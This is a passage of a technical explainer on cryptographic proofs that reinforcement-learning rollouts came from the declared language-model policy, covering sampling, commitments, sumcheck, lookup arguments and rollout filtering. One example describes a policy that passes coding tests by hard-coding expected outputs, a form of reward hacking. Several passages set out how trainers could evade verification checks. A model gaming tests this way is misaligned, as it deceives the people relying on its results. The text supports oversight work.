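# Proving that reinforcement learning rollouts were sampled from the current language model

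## Rollouts, sampling and cryptographic proofs: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model generates answers to a set of problems, a program or a second model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each complete answer is called a rollout, and the model with its weights at a given training step is called the policy. An outsider who wants to know where the rollouts came from currently has to trust the developer's account. With cryptography, the developer could instead attach to each rollout a proof that the policy at the stated training step generated it, and an outsider could check the proof without seeing the weights.

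Similar proofs already exist for the ordinary use of language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a prototype called FlashProve, and in the same month Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system from the company MoonMath.ai. Both tie a model's reply to a fixed set of weights, but only Sable's proof also covers the random choice of tokens. Reinforcement learning is harder. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a way to verify the earlier phase of training, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text. It lists reinforcement learning as an open problem because the model produces the training text along the way, so the developer can't fix the dataset in advance.

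### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as math problems with known answers. The policy generates several rollouts for each prompt, and these differ because generation involves random draws. A scorer then rates each rollout. The scorer can be a model trained to imitate human preferences or a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on the final answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) covers training that uses programs as scorers.

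Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for one problem and only the first is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each rollout with its own group, so the first gets +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) In its simplest form, the update moves the weights along the average of

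A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

over all rollouts y. Here π(y) is the probability that the policy assigns to the rollout, ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that rollout more likely, and A(y) is the score relative to the group. After the update the policy is a slightly different model, and the next step begins with fresh rollouts.

Even small experiments generate a lot of text. The runs in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 1,024 rollouts per update. In the run on Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, the median rollout grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. If the average was close to the median, a late training step generated about four million tokens, each a separate random choice that a proof would have to cover.

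Rollouts are on-policy if they come from the same weights that the next update will change. Real training systems meet this definition only approximately. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), generation runs ahead of training to save time, so a group of rollouts that starts under the weights of step N may finish under those of step N+k. A mismatch remains even without this lag, because most systems generate with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two round their arithmetic differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the two programs give the same token different probabilities under identical weights, which makes nominally on-policy rollouts slightly off-policy. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) makes the same point about pipelines that wait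 for every rollout to finish before updating.

### How the policy generates a token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the computer runs a forward pass, which evaluates the model on the text so far and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Real vocabularies are large (Qwen2.5-32B, the main test model in Sable, has 152,064 entries), so the table uses only four tokens to show the procedure. It gives example logits for these tokens when the text so far is "6 × 7 is".

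| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% | 66.5% |
| equal | 2 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| the | 1 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 9.0% |
| 48 | 0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% | removed |

The software turns logits into probabilities by dividing each logit by a number called the temperature, taking the exponential, and scaling the results so that they add up to 1. With logits z and temperature T, token i gets the probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one makes unlikely tokens more common.

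Top-p sampling then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1 with p = 0.9, the tokens "42" and "equal" together reach only 88.1%, so "the" stays in and "48" drops out. Scaling the three remaining probabilities up to sum to 1 gives the last column. Settings vary between projects. *ThinkPrior* (2026) used a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 1.0, which removes no tokens, for its training rollouts, while *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) used 0.8 and 0.95 to study how many attempts a problem needs.

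Finally, the software draws a token by taking a random number between 0 and 1 and adding up the probabilities down the column until the total passes that number. If the number is 0.72, the total is still too low at "42" (0.665) but high enough at "equal" (0.910), so the software picks "equal". It appends "equal" to the text and runs the model again on "6 × 7 is equal", where "to" presumably has the highest logit. The software repeats these steps until the model produces a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit.

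Computers derive the random numbers used in sampling from a short starting value, the seed, so the weights, prompt, settings and seed together determine the whole rollout. This makes a proof conceivable, but a small rounding difference can change the result. If rounding moved the boundary after "42" from 0.6653 to 0.6651, a draw of 0.6652 would select "equal" instead of "42", and all the text after that point could change.

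### Who would want a proof, and why

Outside auditors are the most obvious users. In May 2026 the research organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Much of the discussion concerned finished models. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator today cannot confirm that the model it tested is the model the company serves. Similarly, if a developer reports that a model learned only from its own answers to a declared set of problems, an auditor of the training run cannot tell whether that is true.

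Treaty inspectors would face the same question and would get less goodwill from those they inspect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break the verification of a future agreement into subgoals, one of which is to check that developers produced their trained models, and those models' outputs, in the way they claim. Anthropic also mentions checking compliance with AI pacing requirements as a possible use of its proofs.

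The third case is commercial. A training network may collect rollouts from strangers' machines, as Prime Intellect did for its model INTELLECT-2. A machine's owner could secretly run a smaller, cheaper model and collect the same reward. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Prime Intellect, addresses a closely related problem by checking whether a hosting provider runs the model it claims to run. The training network has the weights and distributes them itself, so there is nothing to hide from whoever does the checking.

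The update formula above averages over rollouts in proportion to how often the policy produces them, so rollouts from a different source change what the average measures. If another model generated the text, each update moves the policy toward the best answers of that other model, which an inspector may never have examined. If old weights generated it, the update responds to behavior the policy may no longer have.

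Selecting rollouts by hand is the least visible of these substitutions. A policy might solve a coding task properly in 45% of its rollouts, pass the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs in 5%, and fail in the other 50%. Eight honestly sampled rollouts would include 0.4 hard-coded solutions on average. But a trainer that secretly draws about 80 rollouts can expect four hard-coded solutions, and can record only those and four failures. Training then reinforces only hard-coding, even though every recorded rollout came from the right weights. A useful proof therefore has to establish which random numbers were used for sampling, as well as which model.

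Off-policy data is not itself a sign of cheating. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) cites evidence that sudden jumps in the gap between generating and training software contributed to collapsed runs, but it also proposes a training objective designed for rollouts from older weights, which a developer might reasonably use. The outsider needs to know whether the rollouts came from the declared source.

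Ordinary record-keeping does not prove that rollouts were sampled from the current model. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tested a reinforcement learning log in which every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so later changes can be detected. The paper states that an intact log that others can replay does not establish that the claimed training procedure produced it, or that the logging software recorded the run faithfully.

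Even a perfect proof of sampling would not show whether the developer correctly scored the rollouts or computed the weight update. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list separate checks for those steps.

### Provers, verifiers and commitments

In a cryptographic proof system, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. Here the prover is the developer, or the stranger's machine, and the verifier is the auditor, the inspector or the training network. The verifier relies on soundness, which means that a prover with realistic computing power has only a tiny probability of getting a false statement accepted. For Sable, Solberg puts that probability at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, or about one in 10³¹.

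The statement has to refer to particular weights, and the verifier may not be allowed to see them. So the prover first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without listing them. A common construction is the Merkle tree. The prover cuts the data into blocks, computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. Changing one weight changes that value, and finding two sets of weights with the same value is computationally infeasible. The prover can later reveal a single block, along with the few hashes needed to recompute the final value from it, and the verifier can confirm that the block was part of the committed data.

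Some proofs are also zero-knowledge, which means that they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A developer with secret weights needs this property. FlashProve hides the weights, but Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each Sable proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that a recipient could reconstruct the entire model from about 19,000 proofs by linear algebra. This is harmless for a model anyone can download, but it would gradually expose the weights of a closed one.

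### Sumcheck and lookup arguments

Most of the work in a forward pass is multiplying large matrices, and a verifier who repeated those multiplications would gain little from a proof. The sumcheck protocol avoids the repetition by reducing a claim about a huge sum to a check at one random point. It applies to matrix multiplication because every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The protocol treats a matrix as a function of its row and column numbers and extends that function linearly beyond the matrix's actual rows and columns. An error in a single entry then changes the extended function almost everywhere, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose it.

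In a small example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Numbering rows and columns from 0, the verifier randomly picks row 2 and column 3 of C, which lie outside the matrix, and uses the straight-line rule to calculate their values. Row 2 of C is (19, 22) + 2 × (24, 28) = (67, 78), and extending that row to column 3 gives 67 + 3 × 11 = 100. By the same rule, row 2 of A is (5, 6) and column 3 of B is (8, 10). If C is right, their dot product, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10, must equal 100, and it does.

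With large matrices this sum is still long, so the prover sends a polynomial, g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k², whose values at 0 and 1 should add up to the sum. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks another random number, say k = 4, and computes g(4) = 144. It compares this with the product of one value from each extended matrix, 9 from A and 16 from B, which is also 144. The prover also supplies a proof that the value from the weight matrix agrees with the commitment.

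Suppose the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50. The target would be 106, and the honest polynomial would fail the first check. A false polynomial that adds up to 106 can agree with the honest one at no more than two values of k, and Sable picks its random values from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Each doubling of the sum's length adds one round, so a sum of 8,192 products needs 13. In practice the verifier does not have to be present, because both sides can compute the "random" numbers by hashing everything the prover has sent so far.

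Sumcheck works for additions and multiplications of integers. Graphics processors use rounded decimal arithmetic, where the order of the additions changes the result, so sumcheck does not directly work for it. Sable and FlashProve therefore both prove a version of the model that runs on integers.

That leaves operations such as the exponential, which are neither additions nor multiplications. For these, provers use a lookup argument: they write out a fixed table of inputs and outputs and prove that every pair in the computation appears in it. A small table for 10 · e⁻ˣ, rounded, has the rows (0, 10), (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Suppose the computation uses (1, 4), (0, 10) and (1, 4) again. The prover declares how often it used each row. A random multiplier then turns each pair into a single number; with 100, the pair (1, 4) becomes 1 + 100 × 4 = 401 and (0, 10) becomes 1000. In LogUp, the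 variant that Sable uses, the check is whether

1/(Z − 401) + 1/(Z − 1000) + 1/(Z − 401) = 2/(Z − 401) + 1/(Z − 1000)

holds at a random value of Z. The left side has one term per use, and the right side has one term per table row, multiplied by its declared count. A prover that slipped in the wrong pair (1, 5) would have a term 1/(Z − 501) on the left that no table row could match. Sable's table for the exponential in the model's attention layers covers about 8.4 million inputs, and Sable handles rounding and the exponentials of the sampling step with lookups too.

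## Stating exactly what has to be proved

A proof system needs a precise mathematical statement. "The current model wrote this rollout" is too vague because it doesn't specify which weights count as current, where the random numbers came from or whether the text is complete. Cryptographers make such a claim precise by writing it as a relation, a list of conditions that connect a public statement with the prover's private data, in this case the weights.

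### The claim for a single reply

Sable's relation for an ordinary reply is a good template. Solberg puts five items in the statement:

- C, the commitment to the weights;
- D, the decoding rule, which consists of the temperature, the maximum length G_max and the stop tokens that end a reply;
- x, the prompt;
- y, the generated tokens y_1, …, y_G;
- n, a random 256-bit number supplied by the client.

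Both sides compute the seed by hashing n together with C, x and D. The statement is true for weights W if three conditions hold:

1. C is a commitment to W.
2. For every t from 1 to G, y_t is the token that D picks from the logits of the model with weights W on the text x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}, using the t-th random number from the seed.
3. None of the tokens before y_G is a stop token, and either y_G is a stop token or G = G_max.

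"The model" here means the exact integer model, so condition 2 is deterministic once the seed is fixed. For given C, D, x and n, only one y satisfies the relation.

Condition 2 constrains the tokens themselves, because checking the model's internal calculations is not enough. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network that pays strangers to generate rollouts on their machines and compares fingerprints of the model's hidden states, its internal vectors. Early in the deployment, the team found two ways around this check. A participant could generate the text with a smaller model, then run the correct model over the finished text to get the right fingerprints. Or they could alter the first few tokens to give away the answer, which made the rest of the solution much shorter. Condition 2 rules out both methods because the correct model did not sample the text, even though the hidden states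 are the ones it computes on that text.

Sable's verifier has to convert the prompt text to tokens itself and see the whole sequence, including any system prompt, because a hidden prefix would change the statement being proved. In training, such a prefix could contain the solution to the problem, so the x in the claim has to be the same token sequence that the update uses.

Rollouts that call tools contain text that the policy did not write. *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for data-analysis agents, has training code that records a mask separating the policy's tokens from tool responses. If the statement includes such a mask, condition 2 can apply only to the policy's tokens, with the tool's text counted as further input. A separate claim then has to establish where that text came from, because otherwise the trainer could pass off any text as a tool response.

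### Why the stopping rule belongs in the claim

Without condition 3, every prefix of a valid rollout would also be valid. If 500 tokens satisfy condition 2, so do the first 200. Solberg includes the stopping rule for this reason, and notes that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as if it were a complete, shorter one.

In training, cutting a rollout short can change its score. Suppose a rollout reaches the correct answer, 42, then revises it and ends with 48. If the scorer reads the last number in the text, the full rollout gets 0, but a version that ends right after "42" gets 1. A trainer who is allowed to choose where rollouts end can therefore raise or lower scores without changing any of the tokens that remain.

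The operator of a paid machine has a simpler motive to end rollouts early, since short rollouts take less compute to generate. To prevent this, *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) requires a rollout either to reach the maximum length or to end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10%. This check can reject honest rollouts and accept dishonest ones. If the stop token has a probability of 5%, an honest machine will pick it one time in twenty, and the check will reject the result. If the probability is 20%, an honest machine will stop one time in five, but a dishonest one can stop every time and pass. Under the exact relation, the random number for that position determines whether the rollout ends there.

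G_max also has to be fixed before generation. Otherwise the trainer could cut a rollout at 200 tokens and declare afterwards that 200 was the limit. Limits vary even within a project. *Mellum 2* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026), a report on a coding model from JetBrains, reports caps on the total sequence of 16,384 tokens for one variant of the model and 40,960 for the other.

### From one reply to a training step

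Training adds a step number k, the position of each rollout within its group, and a link between the weights and the previous update.

The position matters because all rollouts in a group share the same prompt, weights and decoding rule. If they also shared the client's number n, Sable's single-reply relation would give them the same seed, and all eight or sixteen answers would be identical. Sable's batched relation covers several sequences with one n and gives each its own random numbers, using number bG + t for token t of sequence b. But it requires all outputs to have the same length G, and rollouts rarely have equal lengths. The formula would also need G before the rollouts' lengths are known.

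A training relation can avoid this by computing each random number from the step's seed s_k, the prompt number i, the rollout number g and the token position t:

u_t = PRF(s_k, i, g, t)

PRF stands for pseudorandom function, a fixed function whose outputs look random to anyone who does not know the seed. (The trainer must not be able to steer s_k, which is a problem of its own.) The relation for rollout g on prompt i at step k then reads:

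1. C_k is a commitment to W_k.
2. x_i is prompt i on the list for step k.
3. For every t, y_t = Pick_D(F(W_k; x_i, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), u_t), where F computes the logits and Pick_D applies the decoding rule.
4. The rollout ends according to the stopping rule.

These conditions show that some committed weights generated the rollout, but not that those weights belong to this training run. A trainer could commit to a different, stronger model at every step, and every rollout proof would still pass. So C_1 has to be the commitment to the declared starting model, and for every later step k, a separate update proof has to show that updating W_{k−1} with the rollouts and scores from step k−1 produces W_k. The rollout and update proofs must refer to the same C_k and the same recorded rollouts, because otherwise each could be true of a different run.

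A Sable client gets the weight commitment from a public registry, along with a digest of all the constants outside the weights, such as rounding shifts and lookup tables. Solberg warns that the server must never supply these values, because a server that chooses the tables changes the function. Anyone can recompute both the commitment and the digest from an open model's published weights, but only the trainer can do so while a closed model is in training. The update proof therefore also has to include the conversion from the trained floating-point weights to the integer model. The trainer has to renew the commitment after every update, and the work this takes depends on the commitment scheme.

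The overall record could follow the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues for the earlier phase of training. The trainer publishes a hash of the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights before the run. It then links the records of all steps in a chain of hashes, and the auditor signs the end of the chain before revealing which steps it will check. In reinforcement learning, a list of prompts would replace the dataset. The proofs can come later if the commitments are made on time.

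### Rollouts that span several versions of the weights

The relation so far assumes that one set of weights generated the whole rollout just before the update. This assumption can fail even when generation waits for every rollout to finish. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of splitting a batch into smaller parts and updating the weights after each part. With four parts, the last three updates use rollouts from an earlier version of the weights. A provable claim therefore needs version numbers and an age limit instead of the word "current".

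In asynchronous training, as in *Avalon-M1*, the weights can also change during a rollout. Mellum 2's training system allows a rollout to span two consecutive versions, and its tokens may be at most two training steps older than the policy in the update. *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) works with partial rollouts. Once enough rollouts have finished to fill a batch, the system pauses the unfinished ones, updates the weights and resumes the paused rollouts under the new version. A long rollout can therefore contain segments from different policies. The scheduler in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids such mixtures by letting each generating machine finish its current batch before loading new weights. With this scheduler, a claim that gives one version number for a rollout is true, although that version may be old.

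Fu and colleagues prove that a mixed rollout is equivalent to one sampled from a single "behavior policy", which might use version 7 for the first 1,000 tokens and version 8 for the rest. The equivalence is enough for their training objective, which only needs the probability of each token under the version that generated it. It doesn't help a verifier much, because the composite policy has no single set of weights to commit to, and the claim that version 8 generated the rollout would still be false.

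For a rollout with J segments, the true statement contains a version for each segment, v_1 < … < v_J, and the position where each segment starts. *Li²SAO* (2026) uses similar notation in its training objective, with a version v_t for each token. Condition 1 applies to every version, and condition 3 uses the weights W_{v_j} for the tokens in segment j. Only the last segment has to satisfy the stopping rule. To enforce an age limit of L steps at step k, the verifier checks that k − v_1 ≤ L, since the first segment is the oldest.

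#### The stored attention state

The logits of a mixed rollout are not well defined until a rule also specifies how the system handles the KV cache after a weight update. This cache stores vectors called keys and values, which the model computes for each token and which attention uses when the model processes later tokens. After an update, the system can either recompute the cache under the new weights or keep using the old one.

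Mellum 2, AReaL and *KV4-RL* (2026) recompute the cache, while *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe systems that keep it. *PipelineRL* (2025) compared the two options and found that keeping the old cache moved the sampling distribution only slightly further from the current policy, so its system keeps the cache to save work. This is sensible for training, but an exact proof does not allow even such small differences, so the statement has to specify whether the system recomputes or keeps the cache. It also has to specify the number format, since KV4-RL compresses the cache to 4-bit integers.

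The rule affects how much there is to prove. Take a prompt of 200 tokens and a rollout of 6,000 tokens in three equal segments, each from a different model version. If a single version had generated the whole rollout, the proof would cover a pass over 6,199 positions, because the model never has to read the last generated token. If the system recomputes the cache, each version has to process the text from the beginning to the end of its own segment. That makes 2,199 + 4,199 + 6,199 = 12,597 positions, about twice as many. If the system keeps the cache, the total stays at 6,199, but the last version uses keys and values from two older sets of weights. The proof then has to connect three weight commitments within one computation, which Sable's relation does not cover.

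#### Where the switch happens

Segments also create a way to cheat. In the system described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, generation can stop for a weight update after any token, and the exact position depends on machine timing that a verifier cannot reconstruct. A trainer who dislikes how a rollout continues after token 1,100 could claim that the new weights took over there and generate the rest again. With thousands of possible switch positions, a single seed would allow thousands of different rollouts that pass verification.

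A fixed token budget removes this choice. If every unfinished rollout gets exactly 1,000 new tokens per training step, the token count determines the switch positions. Fu and colleagues note that earlier systems with partial rollouts used a fixed length budget, while AReaL interrupts generation dynamically. A provable system would have to return to a fixed budget and give up some speed.

RollVerify needs an additional rule because it deliberately regenerates text. After each update, it checks how much the probabilities of the existing tokens have changed, cuts an unfinished rollout where the change is too large, and later continues from there. This helps preserve accuracy. On Qwen3-8B-Base, plain partial rollouts reduced training time from 98.1 to 51.6 GPU-days, but the average score on four math benchmarks fell from 57.3 to 45.9. RollVerify scored 57.2 and took 57.5 GPU-days. But to a verifier,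 a regenerated ending is a second draw at the same positions, so the statement would have to include the discarded text and an attempt number, together with a proof that the declared threshold required the cut.

### Rollouts that the trainer leaves out

Even with a valid proof for every recorded rollout, a trainer could generate extra rollouts and record only some of them, as in the earlier example with hard-coded solutions. To rule this out, the trainer has to commit to the ordered list of prompts, the number of rollouts for each, the decoding rule and the filtering rule before generation starts. The seed for the step becomes known only after the trainer has committed.

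From that point on, each pair (i, g) of prompt number and rollout number has exactly one valid rollout. If the trainer dislikes rollout 3 on prompt 17, running it again produces the same text, and text from another seed fails the proof. If the trainer leaves the rollout out, the verifier notices the gap. The completeness claim for step k is therefore:

*For every pair (i, g) on the list, the record contains the one rollout that satisfies the relation, and the update used exactly those rollouts that the filtering rule keeps.*

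The trainer must commit to the list before learning the seed. Otherwise, they could privately try many lists and commit to the one with the most convenient results.

INTELLECT-2 provides part of this protection. Each machine uses its address, the step number and the number of its earlier submissions to compute which problems to work on. Validators repeat the calculation, so the machine cannot pick easy problems. But the checks do not fix the random numbers used to sample tokens, so a machine could still generate several answers to an assigned problem and choose which one to submit.

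Solberg discusses a related problem for ordinary replies, where a server could refuse to answer until a client's new random number gives a seed that favors the server. One suggested defense is a commitment that obliges the server to answer, and the list has the same effect. The exception is that Sable's integer model is undefined on inputs where an intermediate value leaves its allowed range, so an honest prover has nothing to prove. Anyone can confirm such a failure if the weights are public, but with secret weights the verifier would need a separate proof of the failure, or at least a strict cap on how many failures it excuses, because each one could be a rollout that the trainer wanted to discard.

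The list controls what enters the update. It does not prove that the trainer's computers generated nothing else, and a trainer may have harmless reasons to run the policy on other prompts. An agreement that restricts all generation would need physical evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes getting it from network taps, with records detailed enough to identify every forward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also want taps because, without an independent witness, a trainer could fabricate a consistent set of commitments for computations that never happened.

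### Legitimate filtering

Developers also discard rollouts for good reasons. If all the rollouts in a GRPO group get the same score, every score equals the group average, so the group has no effect on the update. Mellum 2's training used 4,096 rollouts per step, 16 for each of 256 prompts. The system generated about 1.5 times that many and discarded the groups with identical scores. Templar Research reports generating three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use. After removing groups with identical scores, its trainer ranks the rest by reward per token and by how much the scores vary, and keeps the top fraction.

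Such filters are compatible with the completeness claim if the rule is fixed in advance and the verifier can check its result, so the discarded rollouts need proofs too. Otherwise, a trainer could drop any group by asserting that its scores were identical. For a step like Mellum 2's, the number of rollouts to prove rises from 4,096 to about 6,100, and Templar's filter would require three to four times as many proofs as the update has rollouts. A ranking is also harder to check than a threshold, because whether one group is kept depends on all the others. Whether the scores are correct is a separate claim.

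Removing one rollout from a group changes the advantages of the others, so the rule has to specify how to handle groups. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, removing one failure raises the average from 0.25 to 0.33. The successful rollout's advantage falls from +0.75 to +0.67, and the remaining failures go from −0.25 to −0.33. The filter for old rollouts in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) avoids this by removing the whole group when it rejects one member. Mellum 2 excludes individual rollouts from the loss if they exceed the length cap, so a provable version of its rule would have to specify whether they still count toward the group average.

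Filters that depend on timing are the hardest to verify. KV4-RL trains on the oldest 128 completed groups and carries unfinished rollouts over to later steps, so machine speed partly determines which groups finish first. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) assumes that delays make rollouts older without biasing which ones come back, but an auditor can't assume this about a trainer who controls the schedule. A deadline for every listed rollout helps only partly, because under a rule like Motif 3's, which discards rollouts more than one step old, a trainer could stall an unwanted rollout until it expires. The fixed token budget also helps. With 1,000 tokens per step, a rollout of 2,500 tokens finishes in its third step, so the verifier can compute when each group should have been ready.

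## Proving the model's computation over a whole rollout

For every token in a rollout, the relation refers to the logits that the model computes on the text before it. Taken literally, this means running the model once per token, each time over the whole text so far, and proving every run. With a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 8,000, the first run covers 500 positions and the last covers 8,499. The total is

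500 + 501 + … + 8,499 = 35,996,000,

or about 36 million token evaluations for a single rollout. Proving an evaluation takes much longer than computing it, so this would be hopeless. But almost all of the work is repetition, and the prover can avoid it.

### One pass over the finished text

Most language models are causal, meaning the computation at each position uses only the tokens up to that position. Adding a token at the end therefore leaves all earlier results unchanged, and a single forward pass over the finished text yields the same logits at every position as generating it token by token. Researchers call this a teacher-forced pass because the model reads the recorded tokens instead of ones it has just chosen.

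For the prompt "6 × 7 is" and the answer "equal to 42" followed by a stop token, the pass reads seven tokens, "6 × 7 is equal to 42". The software picked "equal" from the logits at "is", "to" from those at "equal", "42" from those at "to", and the stop token from those at "42". The model never has to read the stop token, so a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens, including the stop token, need P + G − 1 positions. In the larger example, that makes 8,499 positions instead of 36 million, a reduction by a factor of more than 4,000. The model also has to be deterministic, because otherwise the later pass might produce slightly different logits from the ones the software used.

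A pass that takes the recorded tokens as input can still check them, because the first wrong token in a rollout always follows correct text. Suppose a trainer changes "42" to "48" in the record. Everything the model computes after "48" is then based on false text. But the logits used to choose that token depend only on earlier tokens, so they are correct, and together with the random number for that position they select "42", so the check fails there. If the check passes at every position, there is no first wrong token, and the whole rollout is correct.

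This argument only works if the proof checks every token. A proof about the last token alone would leave the source of the other 7,999 unverified. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default policy checks one token after a window of 1,024. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than picking the most likely token. For a training rollout, the prover needs the logits at all 8,000 generated positions, which is about 1.2 billion numbers with Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary of 152,064 tokens.

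Software that generates text also avoids the repetition by storing keys and values in the KV cache. A proof can't copy this shortcut without much more computation. Many proof systems represent a computation as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications with no memory to write to and read from later. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepProve* that encoding the generation process would require either a circuit that grows with the square of the sequence length or a computationally expensive model of memory. Their system avoids both by certifying the finished sequence. They tested it on GPT-2 and Gemma 3 and describe it as the first to prove all generated tokens efficiently. They say earlier systems covered a single token or concentrated on components such as softmax.

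### What happens inside a layer

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers. The model represents each position in the text as a vector of 5,120 numbers, and each layer adds to this vector twice. First, attention adds information from earlier positions. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in between, processes each position separately, and its output is added to the vector.

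With sumcheck, proving a matrix multiplication takes far fewer operations than performing it. One MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 × 27,648 entries, and applying it to 8,499 positions takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), the first zero-knowledge system built specifically for large language models, uses a sumcheck in which the prover's work grows only with the size of the two input matrices, which here have about 185 million entries in total. The usual method needs about four multiplications per entry, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) reduces the main step to about one addition per entry. It takes advantage of most entries being small integers and many being zeros added as padding.

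The larger cost comes from rounding. Multiplying 8-bit integers and adding up thousands of products gives numbers of up to 29 bits, and the software has to round these back to 8 bits before the next multiplication. Rounding is neither addition nor multiplication, so the prover supplies the result and shows that it is the right one. To divide 1,003 by 16 and round to the nearest integer, for example, the prover supplies c = 63 and shows that

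0 ≤ 1,003 + 8 − 16c < 16.

With c = 63, the middle term is 3, which is in range. With c = 62 it would be 19, and with c = 64 it would be −13, both out of range. A lookup in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15 proves that the term is in range. Qu and colleagues call such a supplied result "advice" and also use it for division and square roots. They report that an earlier approach needed thousands of relations to prove divisions and exponentials.

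In Sable, a typical rounding step requires one committed number and two lookups for every result. Nonlinear functions add more lookups. The MLP's activation function, SiLU, uses one lookup per value in a table of input-output pairs, and normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length, uses a table of inverse square roots. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B contains about 108 billion lookups, or 26 million per token.

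For a mixture-of-experts model, the proof must also show which experts each token used. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, every layer has 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token uses the eight with the highest scores. Sable's prover names one expert as the threshold and shows that exactly eight experts score at least as high, with a fixed rule for ties. The proof can then leave out the other 120 experts for that token. It needs about a third as many lookups as the proof for Qwen3-32B, a model of similar total size that uses all its weights for every token.

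zkLLM and Sable connect the steps by working backward from a claim about the logits. They use sumcheck to turn each claim about a result into claims about the inputs and weights that produced it, until the remaining claims are about the tokens, which the verifier knows, and the committed weights. For a closed model, even the claims about weights have to stay hidden. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) places these claims inside an outer proof and masks them with fresh random values each time, so its secrecy guarantee does not depend on how many proofs a verifier collects.

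*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately. Each proof includes commitments to the vectors that enter and leave the layer, and a chain of hashes ensures that one layer's output is the next layer's input. The prover can then work on the layers in parallel. The verifier still needs every proof, because a single unproved layer would let the prover replace the vectors passing through it. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per position, compared with 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the work further, into proofs for individual operations that developers can recombine for different model architectures.

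### Attention

Attention compares each position with itself and every earlier position. For each pair, it multiplies a "query" vector from the later position by a "key" vector from the earlier one to get a score. A text of 8,499 tokens has about 36.1 million such pairs. This is almost the same as the number of token evaluations at the start, but each pair requires only a product of two 128-number vectors, not a pass through the whole model. However, each of the 64 layers has 40 attention heads that compare the pairs separately, so there are about 92 billion scores in total.

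The softmax function then turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to 1, and attention uses the weights to average the "value" vectors of the earlier positions. Each weight depends on all the scores at its position. With thousands of scores per position, no lookup table could list every combination.

#### zkLLM's approach

Sun and colleagues built their solution on a lookup argument called tlookup. Like LogUp, it relies on an identity between two sums of fractions, and it uses a sumcheck to show that the fractions are correct and the sums are equal. The fractions don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel, whereas earlier lookup arguments ran largely in sequence.

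The tables also stay small because they are split. For example, a function that rounds its input and then applies a nonlinear step might have 65,536 possible rounded values and 65,536 possible remainders. A single table of all inputs would have about 4.3 billion rows, while separate tables for the rounded values and the remainders have 131,072 rows in total.

For softmax, they designed a protocol called zkAttn. It works as follows:

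1. A sumcheck proves the matrix of scores.
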